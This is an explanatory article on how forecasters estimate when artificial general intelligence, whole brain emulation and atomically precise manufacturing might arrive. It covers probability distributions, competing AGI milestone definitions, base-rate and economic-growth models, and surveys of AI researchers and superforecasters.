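# Forecasting the arrival and effects of transformative technologies: artificial general intelligence, whole brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing

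## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is stated

Nobody has yet developed artificial general intelligence, whole brain emulation or atomically precise manufacturing, but many researchers think these technologies could change human life as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For decades, philosophers, engineers, economists and professional forecasters have tried to estimate when each might arrive and what would follow. Their methods include polling experts and estimating how many operations a brain performs each second. The predicted arrival dates range from next year to never.

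Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. For example, a firm could use the same system as a tax lawyer and a chip designer, and it would do either job as well as an experienced person working remotely.

A whole brain emulation (WBE) is a computer model, built from a scan of a particular brain, that reproduces what that brain does. A laboratory might cut a dead pianist's preserved brain into very thin slices, image every slice, trace the cells and their connections, and run the result as a simulation. If the emulation worked, it would remember the pianist's teachers and the pieces the pianist could play. Its builders would not need a theory of how memory works if their copy of the brain were accurate enough.

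Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology in which machines a few billionths of a metre across assemble products with every atom in a specified place. The usual picture is a desktop factory in which rows of tiny machines bond simple chemicals into larger and larger blocks, and eventually into a finished product such as a bicycle frame of flawless diamond-like carbon.

The three technologies have little in common as engineering, but people study them together because each could change many parts of society at once. AGI would supply almost any kind of mental labour. An emulation is a file, so its owner could copy one trained worker a thousand times. APM could make medicines, computers and weapons all cheap. The statistician Nate Silver devised a "Technological Richter Scale" to rank inventions by breadth of impact, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture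 at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. A panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered level 8 the most likely level for AI by 2040.

They also lack a close precedent. Someone forecasting next year's car sales has a century of sales records to work from. There are no records of earlier AGIs, so every method has to rely on indirect evidence from other inventions, the brain, the opinions of people in the field, or trends in today's machines.

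### Macrostrategy

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Macrostrategy* lists artificial general intelligence, whole brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing together. Macrostrategy, the field that grouped them, is the study of how present actions may influence the long-term future of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which he directed from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. In a talk also titled *Macrostrategy*, Bostrom (2016) listed topics that anyone who wants to do the most long-run good must grapple with. These include existential risk, future technological transformations, "predictability horizons" and "crucial considerations", which are facts or arguments that could overturn a whole plan.

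Forecast dates help philanthropists decide what to fund. Training schoolchildren to become safety researchers may be worth funding if they expect AGI in fifty years, but not if they expect it in three. Dates also matter for differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive.

Bostrom now directs research at a successor body, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre for such questions, has also shut. *Macrostrategy research*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated, AI-relevant macrostrategy, and names the research group Forethought as the clearest example of an organisation doing it. 80,000 Hours adds that it is becoming difficult to do serious macrostrategy without some attention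 to AI. The forecasting literature also concentrates on AI, with far more forecasts of AGI than of the other two technologies.

### How to read a date

A forecast of "AGI by 2040" means little until the forecaster attaches a probability. The standard form is a probability distribution over years, which gives the chance that the technology arrives in each year. Adding these chances from today through year t gives F(t), the chance that the technology has arrived by the end of year t. The median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% points are the years in which it reaches 10% and 90%. The forecaster thinks arrival before the 10% point or after the 90% point is unlikely but does not rule out either.

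Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, published such a forecast in the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Lifland put the chance of coding being fully automated at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 (the median) and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it, a spread that the median alone would not show. Lopsided forecasts like this are common because a technology cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit to how late it can arrive.

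Forecasts with the same median can still differ considerably. Suppose that two people forecast the same technology at the end of 2026, and both give a median of 2040.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | under 1% | 10% |
| 2031 | 2% | 30% |
| 2036 | 10% | 42% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 90% | 55% |
| 2100 | 99% | 75% |
| After 2100 or never | 1% | 25% |

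A might be thinking of an engineering project with a known list of steps, while B might think that the current approach will either work soon or get stuck for a very long time. B gives the technology fifteen times the chance that A does of arriving in the next five years, enough to turn a remote possibility into something a government should be preparing for now. B is also more sceptical about the long run, and does not reach 90% probability before 2100.

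The bottom row matters because a forecast curve need not reach 100%. A technology might be impossible, or civilisation might collapse or decide against it. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Some methods leave no room for "never". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to them. A gamma curve always approaches 100% over time, so the fitted forecast implies that the technology will eventually arrive, even if the respondent believes it might not.

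When many people give forecasts, each person is uncertain and people also disagree with one another. A single summary date doesn't separate the two. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, recommends reporting both. It suggests saying that the median expert thinks the automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, then giving the range of answers from the middle half of experts. For 2048 that range starts at 1%, so a quarter of the experts gave automation by then a chance of 1% or less.

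### Forecasts with an "if"

Many published dates depend on a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than 50%. This is approximate because the median of the experts' individual products need not equal the product of their medians. By the same arithmetic, the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

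Other conditions concern what people choose to do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI able to take over AI research to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post urges companies and governments to bring about exactly such a slowdown. Anyone who thinks they might succeed has to mix two forecasts:

P(arrival) = P(arrival if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(arrival if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

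In another invented example, the chance of arrival by some year is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 45%, so arrival is slightly less likely than not, although the forecast without a slowdown was 60%. Conditions also affect scoring. If governments halt development next year and the technology doesn't appear, that won't count against a forecast that assumed they wouldn't halt it.

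### Six milestones that people call AGI

Forecasters usually predict when AI will meet a chosen test, rather than when "AGI" will arrive, and the tests differ a good deal. Two come from the survey by Grace and colleagues: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). One comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Three more come from the AI Futures Project: the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

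| Milestone | What the AI must do | Whom it must match or beat | Limit on cost or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| FAOL | Every occupation, unaided | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional better than 90% of colleagues, at 2025 standards | At most five times the cost of human labour |
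| AC | All the coding at a leading AI company | The company's own coders, working without AI | 5% of the company's computation |
| SAR | All AI research, coding included | A staff of researchers all as good as the company's best, without AI | 1% of the company's computation for research, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks; in the exact test, 95% of remote jobs in the US | Top human experts | Half of US AI computation must suffice for any 10% of those jobs at once |

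HLMI and FAOL are the strictest on breadth because they include physical work. A machine that could do everything except rewire a house would meet neither definition. They are lenient about adoption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could be built would count even if nobody built it. LEAP's AGI must be on sale, but it may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and may cost several times as much as a person.

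TED-AI requires the highest level of skill, that of top experts. AC and SAR are narrow, so an AC might be very bad at drafting a contract. Informally, a company has an AC when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding skill, a SAR needs "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

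Forecasters who use different definitions could name dates decades apart and all be right. For example, a system might do any remote job better than the best professional, but cost ten times a professional's salary to run and be unable to fold a shirt. Given enough chips, it would be a TED-AI. It would not be AGI by LEAP's test, because it costs too much, and it would be neither HLMI nor FAOL.

Wording matters even when two questions seem to mean the same thing. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, yet researchers put the 50% date for FAOL almost 70 years after the one for HLMI. One difference is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". LEAP panelists forecast the year in which more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they are forecasting opinion as well as machines.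 In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes the milestone as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than a professional at the 90th percentile.

AGI forecasts also often refer to a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a stated reliability. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

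### Where the three technologies stand in December 2026

AI is close enough to some of these milestones that people disagree about how far away they are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, which is roughly what SAR requires. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models seem to be weakest at judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress is still exponential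 on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

AC is harder to rule out. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds this consistent with METR's estimate that AI progress at the company has roughly doubled in pace. But this evidence describes people working with AI, while the AC test concerns what the AI could do without human coders.

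Nothing comparable is happening in the other two fields. No one has emulated a human brain. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, but the map is not yet a working model, and a fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. APM is further from a product. In 1989 physicists at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. Laboratories can place single atoms on a surface this way, but nobody has built machines that could assemble something like a bicycle frame with atomic precision.

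## Forecasting from base rates and the history of growth

Some forecasters set aside details like these. A family planning a new kitchen can estimate how long the work will take by adding up the time for each job, or by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Psychologists call the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they supplement the inside view with the outside view. An outside view relies on a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class.

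### Counting failed years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computation the field is using, and that it still hasn't built AGI. Davidson asked what probability the person should assign to AGI being developed by 2036. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

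The method treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The forecaster picks p, the chance that the first trial succeeds, and lowers the estimate after every failure. After n failures:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/2 this is the rule of succession, which Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurdly high for an ambitious research project. Davidson preferred p = 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years.

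By the end of 2020 the field had failed 64 times, so the chance for the next year was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. To get the chance by 2036, multiply together the chances of failing in each of the sixteen remaining years:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 4.2%.

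At the end of 2026 there are 70 failures and ten years left. The chance of failing in all ten is 369/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.6%. The six extra failures barely changed the annual chance, from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI by 2036 fell mainly because six of the sixteen years have passed. On this version of the method, the median arrival year is 2395.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also defined trials by researchers' work and by computation. In the researcher version, a trial is a 1% increase in AI researchers' total years of work to date. Davidson assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year and AI research by 11%, which makes one year of AI research worth about two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 failures become about 159, which lowers the chance of success per trial, but the sixteen years to 2036 now contain about 40 trials. The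 second effect is larger, so the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8%.

In the computation version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million, the cost of OpenAI's GPT-3, to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Together these assumptions imply that the computation used in the largest run would grow by a factor of between two thousand and two million. The central estimate is 15%, partly because Davidson put half the weight on a late starting date, which excludes most of the failed trials.

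The table shows Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. The low, central and high columns start with p at 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 per year.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

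To get an overall figure, Davidson gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Davidson also calculated that the 2036 figure would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

### Who chooses the reference class?

The forecast depends almost entirely on p, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with four groups of cases. Davidson found the most informative group to be technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. Eleven such projects took a median of 75 years, which could support a p as high as 1/50. But all eleven succeeded, and a sample without failures makes research look easier than it is. Davidson's more conservative estimate was 1/300.

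Mathematical conjectures offer the best data but probably resemble AGI the least. Each year, mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures. Davidson also considered inventions that transformed work and society. There have been perhaps two, which suggests a p below 1/130. As a final check, he considered the many transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build at once. If each had a p much above 1/100, the formula would predict an implausible number of revolutions per decade.

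The lowest p that Davidson drew from these comparisons was 1/3000 and the highest was 1/50, which give probabilities of 0.5% and 12% by 2036 under the calendar-year formula. This spread reflects the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and we can't determine from the data which class is right. A sceptic could compare AGI with alchemy, which never turned lead into gold despite centuries of effort. Davidson admits that he picked the four classes because they yielded usable numbers, and he calls the arguments from them fairly weak.

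One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the method, rejected the whole approach, objecting that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real because they are a way of spreading belief over how much total effort AGI might take, and that the inputs affect the answer more than the formula does. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years of effort, its yearly probabilities of AGI were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the model with steps contains no information about how many remain.

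The formula is more useful for answering the common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long and failed. Sixty-four failures reduce a chance of 1/300 only to 1/364, and a chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1/100 can't justify that by the failures alone. They would also have to have thought in 1956 that the problem would probably take many centuries.

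### Hanson's growth modes

Another outside view uses economic history. If AGI would transform the economy, past transformations might show how large the next one would be and when to expect it.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a series of "modes". Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. These are the figures from a version revised in 2000, with the speed-ups worked out from the doubling times:

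| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

If the next mode speeds up by one of the same three factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A new mode can begin as a tiny sector. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every two weeks would be as large as everything else combined after ten doublings, or twenty weeks. Hanson expected a smoother change if the new sector needs goods from the old one, as industry needed farms. Even so, in Hanson's illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041 and by 2047 has multiplied output more than all of human history had before it.

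The precision is misleading, because Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials that matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version, industry doubles output every 15 years and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. In an earlier message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) estimated that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. In a later abstract, Hanson wrote of "days" but said the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

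The dates for the end of the industrial mode are even less reliable. If that mode multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of measuring a mode's length give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

Only two of the three speed-ups in the table are economic, because the change from growing brains to growing bands of hunters was not a change from one economy to another. Two cases can't establish how much speed-ups vary or show that another is coming. There is only one human history, and nobody knows how many civilisations would industrialise and then stay at that pace of growth.

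Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the full arrival of industry around 2060. The three-mode model also predicted that growth after 2000 would be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

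### Roodman's accelerating curve

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog post, points out that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model of this kind. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, it is:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

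Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 63 years, so the curve reaches infinity at that point.

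The economic reasoning behind this is that everyone can use an idea at once. Twice as many workers with twice as many factories make twice as many goods. If their technology also becomes twice as productive, they make four times as many, and can invest more in developing new ideas.

Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, then ran 10,000 simulated histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either way.

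Nobody expects output to become infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues drew a similar curve for world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out. The equation assumes that inventions spread instantly, whereas people take time to adopt them, and it has no limit on energy or natural resources. When Roodman added resources that growth could use up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. Roodman concluded that long-run growth is unstable and could lead to a boom, most plausibly through AI, or to a crash.

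But the model has overpredicted output for decades. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, actual output was near the top of the simulated range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but low in every observation since 1990. A rough calculation that ignores shocks and depreciation gives the model's growth rate as 1 / (B × years until output becomes infinite). If that happens in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

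Falling birth rates are a likely reason why growth has fallen short of its earlier trend. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Then births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. A curve fitted mostly to the earlier period will overshoot unless something else supplies the ideas that a larger population would have had, as AI workers might in some models of automation.

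### How reliable is the ancient data?

Much of the historical data is guesswork. Hanson and Roodman both relied on population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky", or at least "not often". The figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. One set of error ranges that Roodman used runs from 1% for the year 2000 to 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

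Hanson's growth rate for hunters depends heavily on two prehistoric population estimates, one of which was half a million people. Roodman found that the population density and land area behind that estimate multiply to almost 10 million. Kenneth Weiss, the anthropologist who published it, agreed that there was probably a mistake. The 224,000-year doubling time, and the speed-ups on either side of it in the table, therefore deserve little trust.

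Roodman's result is more robust. Lowering or raising the old figures by their full margin of error moves the median only to 2050 or 2043, respectively. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BCE moves it to 2041. Fitting the same model to population instead of output makes a far larger difference, giving 2175. None of these checks corrects the model's poor fit to the years since 1960, the period with the best data.

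The reference-class problem also arises here, because forecasters must choose how much history to use. Data for the past ten thousand years show growth accelerating, but growth has been fairly steady over the past century, and an economist who extrapolates from that century would expect 2.5% a year or less. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* also argues, without extrapolating either trend, that a further jump deserves some probability because growth has sped up greatly in the past and nobody fully understands why. This seems right, but it doesn't help predict when a jump would happen.

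### Base rates and direct evidence

The calendar-year formula would give the same 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 if AI had made no progress since 1956. It lowers the yearly chance even after a year of major advances, because its only input is the number of years without AGI. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, and notes that a prior of this kind isn't worth constructing when better evidence is available. For example, a forecast of the next iPhone's release doesn't need one if Apple has already announced the date.

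Bayes' rule shows how much a forecast still depends on the base rate after new evidence. Davidson's 4.6% is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 21. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI progress seen by December 2026 is twenty times more likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by twenty raises the probability to 49%. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 1% to only 17%, and one of 18% to 81%. So the base rate still matters, but a forecaster who uses nothing else ignores most of what is known about AI. The base rate should count for more with atomically precise manufacturing, where there is much less measured progress to update it with.

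## Asking experts when AGI will arrive

AI researchers see new evidence about AI before most people do, so asking them is an obvious way to improve on a base rate. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked people working on AI or its theory when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. They defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming science continued without major disruption.

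AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the surveys the group has run since 2016. They use the same name and assumption as Müller and Bostrom's survey but a much harder test, because machines must beat human workers at every task. The shared name causes mistakes. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, applies Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to AI Impacts' results.

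### How answers become a date

AI Impacts collects its pairs of years and probabilities in two ways. A random half of the respondents receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and fill in the number of years. The other half receive the years and fill in the probabilities. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, gives these median answers:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
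| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The two halves gave different forecasts of the same event. People who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave it only a 30% chance by then and a 50% chance within 40 years. The earlier surveys showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

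Combining the halves requires a whole curve for each person. The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues used has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. The fitting program picks the pair of numbers that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the respondent's probability for year t₁, and F(t₁) is the height of the curve in that year. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that the worst fits match two points and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This counts as a modest error in the formula because the probabilities differ by only about 10 percentage points, but it reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

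More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Adamczewski replaced them all with more flexible curves that pass through every point, and the combined forecast hardly changed. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method of combining people's answers matters much more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three people give 2%, 10% and 90% for 2050. The mean is 34%, but the median is 10%. If the same people give 10%, 95% and 100% for 2100, the mean is 68% and the median is 95%. One person who expects the technology soon raises the mean in the early years, and one sceptic lowers it in the later ones. In all six questions that Adamczewski compared, the mean was higher than the median at first and lower later.

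Averaging the years instead would give a meaningless result, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which responds more to extreme views. Forecasts of 1% and 10% then combine to 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%. The ordinary mean barely distinguishes the two cases, giving 5.5% and 5.05%. But many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single 0% makes the combined odds zero. Adamczewski estimated that taking the ordinary mean is roughly like averaging the odds after raising every forecast below 10% to 10% and lowering every forecast above 90% to 90%.

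Adamczewski chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight when pooling them. The table shows the result next to a recalculation by the original method. The recalculation gives 2110 for FAOL, close to the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
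| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original method gives 2843 as the 80% date for FAOL because a minority of respondents put it extremely far off, which keeps the mean probability below 80% for centuries. That year shouldn't be read as a prediction. The 50% date also differs from the typical respondent's answer. Respondents who answered in years gave a median of 70 years for that date, which would be 2093.

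### The survey dates since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but six years had passed, so researchers' expected wait had shortened. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put it at 37 years, down from 45. (That calculation used 2059, which the group later corrected to 2060.)

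Then, in a single year, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. The most natural explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. AI Impacts had also expanded the survey to authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The shift did not depend on the format of the question either. Respondents who filled in probabilities tend to give later forecasts, but even their answers implied a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 2022 forecast for both formats together.

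Forecasts for specific tasks changed less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, including folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the forecast dates moved earlier by one year, though 11 moved later. Respondents expected AI to be able to do most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it could do next.

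For the 2024 round, 1,580 researchers answered. AI Impacts summarises their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Why do tasks and occupations give such different dates?

The two milestones should nearly coincide, but in all three surveys the 50% date for FAOL came more than sixty years after the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but suggest several possible reasons.

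One is the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question included. The numbers make it hard for this to be the whole story. The combined forecast gives FAOL a 20% chance by 2051, when HLMI already has a chance of at least 50%. If disruption alone explained the difference, and always prevented automation, the chance of disruption, d, would have to satisfy:

0.5 × (1 − d) = 0.2

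That makes d equal to 60%. Researchers would have to think a disaster large enough to stop AI research was more likely than not by mid-century.

It is also unclear what counts as a "major negative disruption". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Someone who expected governments to do this might or might not count it as a disruption, and their HLMI date would depend on whether they did.

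Respondents' other answers give little support to the possibility that they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Before forecasting FAOL, they named a job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), which does involve a lot of physical work. If respondents had mainly been thinking of physical work, they would probably have named more jobs like electrician and fewer like mathematician.

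Naming that job may have changed the forecast. Respondents to the FAOL question also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just considered five real jobs might notice obstacles that don't come to mind when reading the phrase "every task". Some respondents may also have pictured companies replacing their staff, although AI Impacts had told them to consider only whether replacement was feasible.

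The forecasts also conflict in places where the word "occupation" can't explain the difference. In 2023, respondents expected the hardest of 39 listed tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, to take 27 years, which is three years longer than they expected HLMI to take, even though HLMI includes every task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. But the median respondent who filled in a probability for HLMI gave a 10% chance that machines could do everything by then.

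The simplest explanation is that most researchers have no settled date in mind and come up with one when asked. Adamczewski accepts that, on a strict view, expert opinion here is "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, but pooled the answers to the two questions anyway because readers will remember only one number. So far, that number has nearly always been the HLMI date. Of twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave the dates for both milestones, and thirteen gave neither.

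But pooling hides disagreement among respondents. In the FAOL answers, forecasts for 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a middle figure such as 2073 reflects the views of very few respondents. It seems better to report both dates and treat the gap between them as a measure of how much the question's wording can affect forecasts.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a more recent AGI forecast from the LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the panel's eighth round of questions. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, their chances were roughly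 20% and 60%.

LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date for AGI than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. Yet LEAP's test is easier to meet than the one for HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The panel also answered more than two years after the researchers, following rapid progress in AI. The choice of respondents and the form of the question seem to affect the date at least as much as what the AI has to do.

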